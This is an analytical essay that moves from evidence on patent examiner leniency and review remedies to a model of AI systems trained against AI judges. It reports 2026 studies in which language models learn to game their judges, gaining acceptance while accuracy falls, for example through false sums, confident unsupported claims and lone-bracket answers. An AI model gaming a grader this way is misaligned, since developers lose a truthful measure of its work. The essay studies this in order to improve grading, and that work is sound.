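| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +2.8 points | +1.2 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +6.4 | +1.6 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +10.2 | +3.2 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +13.5 | +5.0 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.1 | +7.7 |
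| GS-14, can sign all decisions alone | 10.2 | 23.4 | +19.0 | +10.8 |

Lemley and Sampat found that longer-serving examiners grant more often, but they had no data on promotions. Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effect of experience from that of promotion because examiners stay at a grade for different lengths of time. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually declined again. Examiners who had been at GS-14 for nine years or more had grant rates about seven percentage points lower than when they first reached that grade. Long service therefore doesn't seem to make examiners steadily more lenient. They may get better at building rejections with experience, until the next promotion cuts the time they have to do it.

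The work also changed as one would expect if examiners were short of time. Obviousness rejections take the longest to prepare, and their share of all rejections fell by 4.4 percentage points between grades GS-7 and GS-14. The share of prior art citations in granted patents that came from the examiner, a crude measure of how much examiners searched, fell by four points.

The last two promotions are harder to interpret because they also remove a reviewer. Up to GS-13, someone with full authority has to approve an examiner's decisions. After adjusting for years of service, more than half of the total rise in grant rates comes at those two steps. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, where the formal review stayed the same, and that examiners who were merely slacking would have no special reason to drop obviousness rejections. That is a good argument that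 time matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect from losing the reviewer.

The extra patents look weaker. Owners tend to let worthless patents lapse, and they were 22 percentage points less likely to renew a GS-14 patent after four years than one granted at GS-7, and 42 points less likely after eight. The extra patents alone can't explain the 42-point gap. Frakes and Wasserman's estimates imply grant rates of about 54% at GS-7 and 73% at GS-14, so about a quarter of GS-14 patents are extra. Even if owners renewed none of those, the overall renewal rate could fall by only about 26 points. Either hurried examiners also do a worse job on patents they would have granted anyway, or the estimate reflects something besides promotion.

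Renewal also measures a patent's value rather than its validity. Schuster found that owners were more likely to renew patents granted by lenient examiners than those granted by strict ones. Perhaps naturally generous examiners allow broad, valuable claims, while examiners short of time allow marginal ones, but neither study tests this.

Frakes and Wasserman calculate that the office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours per application as a GS-7. They extrapolate from the effects of cutting hours to the effect of adding them. The office added two hours to every application in 2010, but they don't estimate what difference that made. Paying for more time would be awkward because renewal fees on existing patents subsidize the examination of new applications. Lemley (2012) points out in *Fixing the Patent Office* that the more bad applications the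 office rejects, the less money it has to examine later ones.

Giving senior examiners more time would presumably narrow the gap in leniency between them and junior examiners, so applicants would gain less from being assigned a senior one. Examiners of the same grade would still differ. Frakes and Wasserman did not study whether applicants behave differently towards examiners with more time.

An office-wide push for quality can even widen the differences between examiners. In *Patent Office Cohorts*, Frakes and Wasserman (2016) examined grant rates around a quality program that the office began in 2003 and 2004. Rates fell somewhat among all examiners, but those who joined afterwards had lower rates from the start and kept them. After adjustment for experience and year, the grant rate of examiners hired in 1993 was about 11 percentage points higher than that of examiners hired in the late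 2000s.

### A second look at business methods

In March 2000, after complaints about weak internet patents, the patent office began to require a second review of every application that an examiner wanted to allow in class 705. *Administrative Patent Levers* (Orozco, 2012) reports that no other class had ever had such a review. The second reviewer spent about an hour on each application and flagged points for the examiner or supervisor to reconsider. Applications that the examiner refused did not get a second review.

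A rule like this will normally lower the grant rate, so a lower rate doesn't show that the rule works. Suppose 50 of 100 applications deserve a patent, and the first examiner allows 40 of those and 20 of the others.

| Second reviewer | Deserving applications granted | Undeserving applications granted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Equally accurate, makes unrelated mistakes | 32 | 8 | 40 |
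| Makes exactly the same mistakes | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Refuses a third of the allowances at random | about 27 | about 13 | 40 |

The reviewer with unrelated mistakes catches most of the bad patents but also refuses eight more good ones. A reviewer who refuses at random produces the same grant rate, but a third of the patents are still undeserved. A reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the first examiner changes nothing. Researchers need a reference grader to tell these cases apart, but nearly all the published figures on class 705 are grant rates.

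Those figures fell steeply. Out-Law, a legal news service, relayed a WSJ.com report that the office had rejected 38% of business-method applications in 1999, 44% in the first quarter of 2000 and 64% in the last quarter. So rejections were already rising before the review could have had much effect. For later years, Patently-O (2005) published the office's numbers for class 705. The abandonments in this table are Patently-O's total of decided cases minus the allowances.

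| Fiscal year | New applications | Allowed | Abandoned | Allowance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 8,700 | 433 | 529 | 45% |
| 2002 | 6,700 | 492 | 1,400 | 26% |
| 2003 | 6,000 | 495 | 2,598 | 16% |
| 2004 | 6,300 | 283 | 2,289 | 11% |

The number of patents allowed rose slightly between 2001 and 2003, but the allowance rate fell by almost two-thirds because applicants abandoned five times as many cases. Some presumably gave up because the office kept refusing them. But many of these applications must date from the internet boom, and companies that had since failed or changed their plans would have had little reason to keep paying attorneys even without the review.

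The same initiative also brought in training, larger quality samples and compulsory searches of particular databases, so even if the office did cause grants to fall, the reason might have been better searching. Orozco thinks the reforms probably reduced grants but says this isn't certain.

A better clue is that allowances rose when the review became milder. By 2005, according to Patently-O, it was a meeting at which the examiner explained the reasons for an allowance to a senior examiner and a supervisor. Allowances in class 705 were heading for more than 700 that year, two and a half times the previous year's number. Orozco cites an office figure of 20% for the grant rate in mid-2007, still far below the 2001 rate but above the low point. This suggests that the stricter review had been holding patents back, but the office was also hiring more examiners for the class, so some of the increase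 may reflect more work getting done.

The office's one measure of accuracy came from a separate quality team, which sampled allowed applications and could reopen those it thought mistaken. The team reopened none from class 705 in fiscal 2001 and only one in 2002, so the second reviewers may have caught the mistakes that the team would have caught. However, both groups worked for the same office with much the same databases, so neither was likely to notice errors that the office's examiners shared. The team's count also leaves out good applications that the office refused. Meanwhile, undecided cases piled up, as the office received about 19,000 more applications in the class than it finished over the four years in the table.

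A similar second review may have returned after the *Alice* ruling. In IPWatchdog's *Alice Experts and the Return of Second Pair of Eyes* (2016), a practitioner named Glasgow said examiner after examiner had described an "Alice expert" in each art unit who had to approve every allowance. If so, examiners in the same unit should decide more alike. The expert's errors would also spread to the whole unit, and an attorney would need to learn one person's views instead of fifteen people's.

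### Did applicants draft around the review?

Class 705 should be a good test of whether applicants respond to a check on one route by switching to another, because the review applied to a class rather than a kind of invention. Allison and Hunter, in a 2006 article quoted in *Why Business Methods Patents*, called class 705 the greatest single concentration of business-method patents, which implies that others lay outside it. Applicants had a fairly obvious way to avoid the class. IPWatchdog's *Business Methods by the Numbers* explained in January 2012 that a claim combining data processing with a particular physical apparatus went to the class for that apparatus.

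New applications in class 705 fell by 31% between 2001 and 2003. Applicants may have drafted around the review, but the collapse of internet companies could also explain the fall. Over the longer run, filings grew from 7,400 in 2002 to 17,231 in 2010, by Orozco's slightly different count. Some inventions could still have moved to other classes while the field as a whole grew. Finding them would require searching neighboring classes, as with the later flight from class 705 after *Alice*.

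Attorneys appear to have known that an application could be steered to a different unit. An IPWatchdog article pointed to an application for a method of analyzing commuting routes, which looked like a business method but went to a unit with an allowance rate of 84% and was patented within months. The article recommended rewording and refiling to escape a hostile unit. One example and a piece of advice don't show how many applicants did this, or whether they wanted to avoid the second review.

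Attorneys who followed the advice could also have been avoiding the wrong unit. Incomplete data in February 2012 gave art unit 3622 an allowance rate of 5.6%. Eleven months later, with a fuller database, IPWatchdog's *Allowance Rates for Art Units Examining Business Methods* (2013) put it at 51.8%. Unit 3689 still had a much lower rate than the rest. But as a reader had pointed out, the units in class 705 also handle different subjects, such as discounts in one and cryptography in another.

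### Quality reviews and a common search

The office's routine second review now covers every field. Its quality team randomly samples about 10,000 pieces of work a year, including some refusals. That is enough to estimate the office's overall error rate, but with more than 9,000 examiners, it amounts to roughly one piece each, far too few to reveal an individual's habits.

Supervisors do assess individual examiners, but GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in 2025 that supervisors don't have to choose the work they review at random and can leave some errors out of the assessment. An examiner can pass even if every piece of reviewed work contains an error.

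Targeted reviews find real mistakes. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Study into Applications with Large Patent Families Raises Questions* (2025) reports that examiners had possibly missed a double-patenting problem in nearly 22% of the allowed applications from large patent families. Double patenting means claiming an obvious variation on something the applicant has already patented, which can extend the owner's exclusive rights. Of the cases with an identified omission, about 60% led the applicant to file a disclaimer, which normally makes the later patent expire with the earlier one, and about 30% led to an amendment.

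An examiner who handles a whole patent family may overlook the same problem each time, and an outside reviewer breaks that pattern. IPWatchdog objected that the office hadn't told applicants about the reviews. That is a fair complaint about due process, but applicants who didn't know about the reviews could hardly have drafted around them.

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (2025) audited these quality reviews, examining 65 decisions on continuations and similar applications in which the quality team had found errors. Supervisors had left 23 of the errors (35%) uncorrected, though in some of these cases the applicant had already removed the problem by changing or dropping a claim. In 51 of the 65 cases, there was no evidence that anyone had coached the examiner, and a review can hardly change examiners' habits if they never hear about it.

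From fiscal 2026, the USPTO planned to aim extra reviews at the areas with the greatest statistical deviation, so that similar applications receive similar treatment. The announcement reported no results. The danger is that reviewers will treat an unusual grant rate as a wrong one. An examiner who refuses more applications than colleagues do may be the only one who searches properly, and bringing that examiner into line would make the whole group share the same error.

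A USPTO pilot uses AI to produce a search report before the examiner's first action. If examiners all start from similar reports, lazy and thorough examiners should differ less in what they find. But if the tool misses a document, examiners who rely on the tool will all miss it too. The announcement of the pilot includes no measurements of either effect.

### Three examiners in Europe

At the European Patent Office, a division of three examiners is responsible for each application, although one of them normally does most of the work before the final decision. In principle, a panel is fairer than the American second review because it checks refusals as well as grants. Suppose each member misjudges 20% of applications, their mistakes are unrelated, and the majority decides. The panel is wrong when at least two members are, which happens in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ of cases, or about 10%. The figure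 stays at 20% if the other two simply trust the member who did the work, or if all three make the same mistakes.

The real divisions probably fall somewhere in between, but none of the studies discussed here measures how much European divisions differ from one another in leniency. The comparisons of twin applications don't measure this either, because they only show whether the American and European offices agree.

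### Appeals and challenges after the grant

Appeals correct only wrongful refusals, because nobody appeals when a lenient examiner grants too much. In unit 3689, which allowed almost no applications, 71% of the cases that the appeal board decided ended in a patent, according to IPWatchdog's 2012 figures. That suggests the board was correcting the unit. But applicants choose which refusals to contest, and the unit's figures included only 18 allowances. The average wait for a patent there was also more than seven years, so many applicants with a good case would have given up first.

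The average wait for an appeal has since fallen from 28 months in May 2025 to just over nine in April 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026). Applicants can therefore get a strict examiner's refusal overturned sooner, which might discourage examiners from issuing refusals they can't defend, though the figures cover only speed.

Someone has to challenge a mistaken grant for it to be corrected. In an inter partes review, a competitor can ask the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board to cancel a patent because earlier patents or publications show that the invention wasn't new or was obvious. A post-grant review allows more grounds but must begin soon after the grant. Lemley argues that most patents never matter to anybody, so examining all of them more thoroughly would waste money. Later challenges are useful because people bring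 them against patents worth fighting over. He adds that courts are a poor place for these challenges because they require "clear and convincing evidence" to invalidate a patent.

If post-grant review corrected individual examiners, the board should cancel more of the patents granted by lenient examiners, after accounting for how often competitors challenge them. None of the studies discussed here tests that. Patent owners can also sometimes avoid the board, as those who sued in Waco often did. The rules on what the board may review can also favor the same drafting that class 705 did. In 2011 Congress created a procedure that let defendants challenge patents on financial business methods, but Orozco quotes an exception for "technological inventions". An attorney who had already presented a payment method as an improvement in equipment would have found it easier to claim that exception.

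This check has become harder to use. IPWatchdog reported that the share of petitions that led to a review fell by 43% after the office used its discretion more often to turn them away. In October 2025, the office's director, John Squires, took over all decisions on whether to begin an inter partes review, so his leniency affects every petition, regardless of who examined the patent.

### Making continuations cost more

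The remaining remedy is to limit repeat filings or charge more for them. The USPTO's *Changes To Practice for Continued Examination Filings* (2007) would have required applicants filing a third continuation to show why they couldn't have raised their new material earlier. Patent lawyers fought the rule and the office dropped it. In a 2012 essay, Lemley saw higher fees as another way to discourage repeat filings.

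In January 2025, the office introduced surcharges on late continuations. The full rate is $2,700 for an application filed more than six years after the earliest filing date it relies on, and $4,000 after nine years. A possible reason is the growth in continuations and similar applications, which rose from about 127,000 in fiscal 2017 to 156,000 in 2023 while total filings stayed flat, according to the inspector general's audit.

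None of the sources discussed here measures the surcharges' effects. They may discourage owners of marginal patents, but $4,000 is small beside the $5 million that Lemley cites as the median cost of taking a major patent case to trial. Applicants can also avoid the surcharges by filing sooner. The charge depends on the patent family's age, not the examiner, so applicants pay the same whether they are returning to a lenient examiner or still trying to persuade a strict one. It is least likely to deter the applicants who gain most from a lenient examiner.

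| Remedy | Measured effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More hours per application | Grant rates rose by 9 to 19 points as promotions roughly halved examiners' hours; owners renewed fewer of the resulting patents | Strong that promotion raises grant rates, fairly good that time is a cause; indirect on accuracy; none on exploitation |
| Second review of class 705 | Allowance rate fell from 45% to 11% between fiscal 2001 and 2004, then partly recovered | Moderate that it reduced grants; weak on accuracy; inconclusive on whether applicants drafted around it |
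| Quality reviews of finished work | Possible missed rejections in nearly 22% of allowances from large families; 35% of errors in an audit sample left uncorrected | Good that reviewers find errors; weak that examiners change |
| AI search reports | None reported | None on differences between examiners |
| Three-member divisions in Europe | None reported | None on differences between divisions |
| Appeals | 71% of decided appeals from one strict unit ended in a patent | Weak, because applicants choose which cases to appeal and the numbers are small |
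| Post-grant challenges | Share of petitions leading to a review fell by 43% | Shows reduced access; none on correcting individual examiners |
| Surcharges on late continuations | None reported | None so far |

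## What does the patent evidence predict for an AI system trained against a judge?

Patent applicants exploit differences between examiners by trying to get a lenient one and by tailoring their work to the one they have. A small numerical model can illustrate how much each tactic would help when the grader is a reward model or an AI judge. Its numbers are invented, so it can suggest whether a change in grading should raise or lower the results, but not by how much.

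### What choosing a grader is worth

If graders' leniency is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an optimizer who can pick the most lenient of five graders gains, on average, about 11.6 points over one who is assigned a grader at random. This is because the highest of five random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The average gain is 8.5 points when picking from three graders and 17.4 when picking from fifteen, the size of a large art unit.

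Ten points is less than the raw variation in examiners' grant rates, which includes chance and differences between technologies. An applicant with a chemical invention can't benefit from the generosity of software examiners. The standard deviation of grant rates was 27 points across the 10,018 examiners in Feng and Jaravel's data, and 17 points over three years in Patent Bots' *Patent Examiner Statistics*, a commercial database.

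The optimizer also has to know who is lenient. Suppose an applicant has seen only twenty past decisions by each examiner, and the average grant rate is 60%. Chance alone gives the observed rates a standard deviation of 11 points, slightly more than the spread in the examiners' true rates. Picking the examiner with the highest of five observed rates gains about 7.8 points, instead of the 11.6 points the applicant would gain by knowing the true rates.

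### What fitting the work to a grader is worth

For tailoring, the model treats presentation as a set of features that have nothing to do with quality, such as length or headings. Let x list how much of each feature the work contains, and let w_j list how much credit grader j gives for one unit of each. The reward for presentation is w_j · x, which means multiplying each amount by its credit and adding up the results. All of this reward is error, since a perfect grader would give none. Presentation also costs the optimizer half of |x|², the sum of the squared amounts, so each further unit of a feature costs more than the last. The optimizer chooses x to maximize

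w_j · x − ½|x|²

The best choice is x = w_j, because at that point a small increase in any feature would lose as much as it gains. The reward is then w_j · w_j, or |w_j|².

Each grader's credits are w_j = s + v_j. The shared error s is the same for every grader and has a squared length of 1. The individual error v_j averages zero across graders, is independent from one grader to the next, and has an expected squared length of 3. The expected reward from a known grader j is therefore 1 + 3 = 4. If work tailored to grader j goes to another grader k, the reward is w_k · w_j. The terms containing v_j or v_k average to zero, so the expected reward is |s|² = 1.

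A simplified example with three invented AI judges shows the same thing. Each judge gives 1 point per unit of length. Judge A also gives 1.73 points (the square root of 3) per unit of headings, Judge B gives the same for citations, and Judge C gives the same for a confident tone. A system trained against Judge A adds 1 unit of length and 1.73 units of headings, which earns 1 × 1 + 1.73 × 1.73 = 4 points. The same additions earn only 1 point from Judge B, who gives nothing for headings. Making them took effort equivalent to 2 points, so under Judge B the system ends up 1 point worse off than if it had added nothing.

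If the developer averages the three judges' scores, the average still gives 1 point per unit of length, but only 0.58 per unit of each other feature, because only one judge in three credits it. The best work contains 1 unit of length and 0.58 units of each other feature, so it scores 1 + 3 × 0.58² = 2. With n graders the score is 1 + 3/n, which is 1.3 for ten graders and never falls below 1. A new judge with a different preference, such as for tables, would give the work fitted to the panel 1 point, all for length.

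The developer could also pick one of the three judges at random for each answer and hide the choice. Each answer then has the same expected reward as under the average, so the optimizer produces the same work and again earns 2. But if it can tell which judge is grading, it can use headings for Judge A, citations for Judge B and a confident tone for Judge C, and earn 4 every time.

| Who grades the work | Expected reward if shared error is 1 and individual error 3 | Expected reward if shared error is 3 and individual error 1 |
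|---|---|---|
| The grader it was fitted to | 4 | 4 |
| Another grader | 1 | 3 |
| The average of three known graders | 2 | 3.33 |
| A new grader, after fitting to those three | 1 | 3 |
| One of the three at random, identity hidden | 2 | 3.33 |
| One of the three at random, identity known | 4 | 4 |

The last column swaps the sizes of the two errors, and a panel or a hidden draw then achieves very little. We can't tell from patent studies which column is closer to the truth, even for examiners. Halving the effort that presentation takes would also double every reward in the table, including the part that comes from shared error.

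### Strategic classification

Computer scientists call a similar conflict strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can change their data at a cost before the Jury applies it. In the paper's example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well and starts to count books, so parents buy an attic full of unread ones. The Contestant changes the data whenever the cheapest change that wins acceptance costs less than acceptance is worth.

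A Jury that knows these costs can raise the bar to keep out unqualified people. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) give an example where scores run from 1 to 100 and people with at least 50 are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and each extra point of score costs a third. If the bar is 50, people with scores of 48 and 49 will raise their scores to reach it. If the bar is 52, nobody below 50 gains by doing so and the Jury makes no mistakes, but people with scores of 50 and 51 have to raise their scores even though they are already qualified.

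This stops working when the required score can't go any higher. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, the only possible scores are 1 and 2. Half the population has a 1 and is unqualified, the other half has a 2 and is qualified, and moving from 1 to 2 costs half of what acceptance is worth. If the Jury requires a 2, everyone gets a 2, so no fixed rule is right more than half the time. But the Jury could publish two rules, one that accepts everybody and one that requires a 2, and promise to pick between them at random after people have settled on their scores. Moving to 2 would then raise an unqualified person's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%, which is worth exactly what it costs, so nobody would move and the Jury would be right 75% of the time. If people could find out in advance which rule applied, accuracy would fall back to 50%.

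Randomness works here, as in the tailoring model, by reducing the benefit of changing the work. But Braverman and Garg prove that it helps only a Jury that can commit to it. Once nobody is gaming, the Jury would do better to apply the strict rule every time, and people who expect that will start gaming again. The law may also require identical outcomes for applicants with identical data. Both problems should be easier for a developer, because the random draw can be part of the training code and no law requires identical answers to get the same score.

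Secrecy offers less protection, because a training run receives the judge's decision on every attempt, and Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. They also found efficient methods for designing rules that resist gaming under some simple cost functions, but proved that in general even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the intractability result to local optima, meaning rules that no small change would improve.

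Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits to the game. In their example, a rejected loan applicant can earn a credential at a loss of 0.6, inflate an income figure at a loss of 0.3, or overstate assets at a loss of 0.2. A liar who is caught ends up 2 worse off than one who succeeds. If the lender checks 5% of each kind of claim, the risk adds 0.1 to the expected loss from either lie, and overstating assets is still the best option, at a loss of 0.3. If it checks 40%, both lies lose at least 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. Checking 15% of income claims and 20% of asset claims is enough to make earning the credential as good an option as either lie.

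With the same numbers, suppose the lender checks 40% of asset claims but still checks only 5% of income claims. Overstating assets then costs the applicant 1.0 and inflating income costs 0.4, so the applicant inflates income instead.

The tailoring model produces this switch if we add a minimum score that the work has to reach. Without that minimum, the optimizer decides on each feature separately, so it doesn't switch. Suppose the trained system needs 2 points for presentation from Judge A. The easiest way to get them is to use half a unit of length and 0.87 units of headings. If the developer strips out the headings, length has to supply both points, so the system needs 2 units of it, four times as much as before.

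### Five predictions

1. A trained system will learn tricks that are partly specific to its judge. Its score should be most inflated with the judge that trained it, less with other AI judges, and least with a reference grader that ignores presentation. In the model these figures are 4, 1 and 0. A developer who checks the results only with a second AI judge would detect the individual error but miss the shared error. The patent evidence for this prediction is indirect. Examiners in the same art unit do object to different things, but there is little proof that attorneys learn one examiner's habits. There are already reports of it in AI, such as the automated prompt optimizer in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) that found one judge's favored keywords and packed them into every explanation. The prediction would be wrong if such gains carried over in full to other judges.

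2. Panels of judges will reduce individual errors and leave shared ones. A panel also helps less if its members resemble one another. Suppose that 2 of the 3 points of individual error are common to all models from one company. Three judges from that company would then leave a reward of 1 + 2 + ⅓ = 3.33, instead of 2. Judges from different companies may have a lot in common too. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found that three of them all disagreed with a human voter in 15.8% of cases, against 3.5% if their disagreements had been unrelated. But each case had only one voter, and an eccentric vote would put all three judges on the other side without any shared error.

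3. Choosing a judge at random will fail if the system can recognize the judge. Patent owners in Waco had to sue before they knew who their judge would be, and random assignment put most of them off, as Ganglmair and colleagues found. Applicants in last-digit art units couldn't choose their examiner either, but they could adapt once the first office action named one. A trained system gets no such letter. It could still pick up clues, for example if one judge always grades coding tasks and another always grades essays.

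4. A check on one trick will divert effort to another. After the Waco reform, some patent owners turned to a nearby division that also had a single judge. How much effort moves should depend on the price of the next-best trick compared with that of honest work. If honest work is the cheapest route left, blocking a trick improves the result, as it did for the loan applicant who earned the credential. The prediction is therefore weakest for tasks that the system can already do well.

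5. Developers who choose their own judge will practice grader selection. During training, a developer is in the position of the patent office and loses by using a judge that is easy to please. A developer who publishes a comparison with rival products is in the position of the applicant. The choice can matter a great deal, since Han and Kim found that the correlation between a judge's ranking of nine chatbots and the human ranking ran from 0.17 to 0.89, depending on the judge. A judge that is generous to everyone is no help in such a comparison, so the gain of 11.6 points would apply to how far judges favor one company's product over the others. Nobody has to intend this. A developer might try five judges and keep the one whose ranking looks most sensible, and a ranking with the developer's own product near the top may well look sensible.

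### Where the comparison fails

Trained systems get far more attempts than patent applicants do. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model in runs of 76,800 graded answers against a judge that never changed, and tricks took hold after the judge had rewarded them between 234 and 804 times. The median examiner in Feng and Jaravel's data processed 119 applications in total, and the average grant rate was 55%. At that rate, a law firm that filed all 119 would have received only about 65 grants. So the thin evidence that attorneys tailor applications to examiners doesn't imply that trained systems will do little tailoring to their judges.

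Attorneys learn more from each attempt than an AI system does, because an examiner has to explain a rejection in writing, while the judge used in training may return only a number. Attorneys can also think of a trick that nobody has tried, or look up an examiner's record before starting. Training can usually reinforce a trick only after the system happens to produce it. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in their model beforehand because it almost never produced them unprompted. In the tailoring model, the optimizer has information about every grader's credits from the start, so a reward of 4 is better read as an upper limit than as a prediction.

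For each round with an examiner, an applicant pays attorney's fees and sometimes an office fee, and often waits months, while another attempt in training takes a little computing time. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the system's original behavior, which works much like the cost of presentation in the model, but Lyu and colleagues used none. When attempts take little computing time and there is no such penalty, the model predicts larger rewards from both shared and individual errors.

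Applicants also have a duty of disclosure to the office, but it only partly restrains them. *Strategic Citation* (2011) estimates from citation data that applicants withhold between 21% and 33% of relevant citations. The delays that Barber and Diestre describe don't necessarily break the rule, because the office eventually receives the documents. Still, an applicant has something to lose by lying, while a system in training isn't required to disclose anything to the judge unless the developer builds in a check.

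Such a check may work differently on a training run than on people. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's theory, loan applicants know the audit policy and respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so a lender could deter them as well with rare checks and heavy penalties as with frequent checks and mild ones. A penalty affects training only if it is applied during the run. If a developer audited one answer in 100,000, there would be about a 46% chance that a run of 76,800 answers contained no audit, and the size of the penalty would then make no difference. Frequent checks with mild penalties should therefore work better in training than the theory implies. A system that could read and reason about the audits might behave more like a human applicant.

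A frozen judge will keep rewarding a trick that an examiner might grow suspicious of. In Han and Kim's study, one judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave the same verdict all three times on every repeated case. But the way examiners change over time doesn't always protect the patent office. Lemley and Sampat found that more experienced examiners tended to be more lenient, so an applicant may face an easier grader in later years, while a frozen judge doesn't become more lenient during a training run.

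The best patent evidence is about selecting graders, which a system in training mostly can't do because the developer decides who grades it. It might be able to if software sends answers to different judges based on their content. If mathematical answers went to a strict judge and essays to a lenient one, a system might learn to write its mathematics as an essay, much as attorneys reworded business methods to reach other art units. Otherwise, the findings on selection apply mainly to developers, and the predictions about trained systems rest on the weaker evidence about tailoring.

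AI judges, however, are much easier to study than patent examiners. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that researchers never see two examiners evaluate the same case. But a developer can have a dozen AI judges grade the same answer within minutes and compare each verdict with a reference grader's. The developer can then directly measure how much of the error is shared across judges and how much is specific to each one.

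## Do AI systems learn the errors of the judge that trains them?

An AI judge's mistakes do little harm unless the system being trained learns to exploit them. In 2026, several research groups trained or tuned AI systems against one judge at a time and checked the results with a separate grader, such as an answer key or a panel of stronger models. In most of these experiments, the judge's scores rose much more than the quality of the work. Only some of the groups showed the same work to other judges, so it is less clear how much the learned tricks depend on the particular judge.

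### Higher scores without better answers

School mathematics is a convenient test because every problem has one correct number. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on GSM8K, a standard collection of word problems. The models had 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. At each training step, the model wrote eight answers to each of eight problems. A judge read each problem and answer without seeing the correct result and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The higher the probability, the higher the reward. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers that earned more than the average reward for the same problem.

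Wang used eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and kept each one fixed during training. At regular intervals, the models being trained answered 200 new problems, which Wang marked against an answer key. The results below are for the smaller model, which trained against seven of the judges.

| Judge (billions of parameters) | Correct answers, start → step 150 | Answers the judge accepts, start → step 150 |
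|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| OLMo-2 (7) | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| OLMo-2 (1) | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |

The larger model held up better. Under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it still solved 61% of the problems at step 150, but the judge's acceptance rate had risen from 66% to 78%. Average accuracy did not rise by more than four percentage points (about one standard error) at any check in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge.

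The accepted errors can look ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The trained model worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The right total is 41, but the 7-billion-parameter judge scored the answer 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it. Every step except the last is correct, so a judge must redo the addition to detect the error.

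Accuracy could also have stayed flat because the training was too short to teach anything, so Wang repeated the training with correct labels, rewarding an answer only if it matched the key. The larger model's accuracy on 500 new problems rose by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's reward, rather than short training, explains that model's flat accuracy. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. Short training may therefore explain its flat accuracy under the best judge, but not its collapse under the weak judges, because its accuracy was still 32% after 150 steps with correct labels.

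To compare how much training exploited each judge, Wang set every judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of correct answers. Wang then calculated what share of the judge's initial rejections of wrong answers training had removed. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers at the start and 47% late in training, so it lost (0.47 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 37%, of its initial rejections. Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers at the start generally lost a smaller share. The correlation was −0.69 across the 12 combinations, with a wide interval of −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family, the larger judge also lost a smaller share.

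Judges of similar size from different families differed widely. Among the three with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the Qwen judge lost 37% of its rejections, the Llama judge 67% and the OLMo-2 judge 85%. A developer could easily have missed this beforehand, because the judges initially differed much less in their chance of scoring a random correct answer above a random wrong one, which was 89% for Qwen, 84% for Llama and 83% for OLMo-2.

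Wang's results give little support to the view, held by some researchers, that the gap in ability between judge and trained model matters more than the judge itself. A judge six times the size of its trained model reached the halfway point of exploitation 3.5 times sooner than a better judge five times the size of its trained model. But 12 combinations of judge and trained model are too few to separate the two explanations, and Wang's judges all answered yes or no without reasoning first.

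The possible damage also depends on how often the trained model is wrong, because a judge's pass rate can't exceed accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that acted as its own judge. When Zhou stopped the model from writing out its reasoning, it solved only 21% of the problems. Training raised the judge's pass rate from 72% to 94% and left accuracy at 20%, a gap of almost 74 points out of a possible 79. In a separate test where the model could reason, accuracy began at 84% and the gap was about 9 points out of a possible 16. Similarly, a patent applicant whose invention clearly deserves a patent has little to gain from trying to trick the examiner.

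### Which errors does training find?

A judge may have dozens of flaws, but a model usually learns to exploit only one or two during a training run. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which flaw the model would exploit first. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the trick's production rate by its acceptance rate and called the result exposure.

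Suppose 2% of a model's answers include the claim that its advanced algorithms have confirmed the result, and the judge accepts 61% of these. With 256 answers per training step, this trick is rewarded 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1, times per step. Suppose another 0.5% of answers include the claim that unnamed theorems prove them correct, and the judge accepts 90% of those. That trick is rewarded only about 1.2 times per step, although the judge accepts a larger share of the answers that use it. The 61% and 90% acceptance rates come from one of the study's judges, and the 2% and 0.5% are invented.

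Lyu and colleagues measured both rates before training for 14 tricks, such as answering with only a single curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". They gave each judge these strings as answers to 471 problems and sampled the model 4,000 times to see how often it produced them. They also gave the judges the correct answers, which Wang's judges did not have, but one judge with 35 billion parameters still accepted a lone bracket on 85% of the problems.

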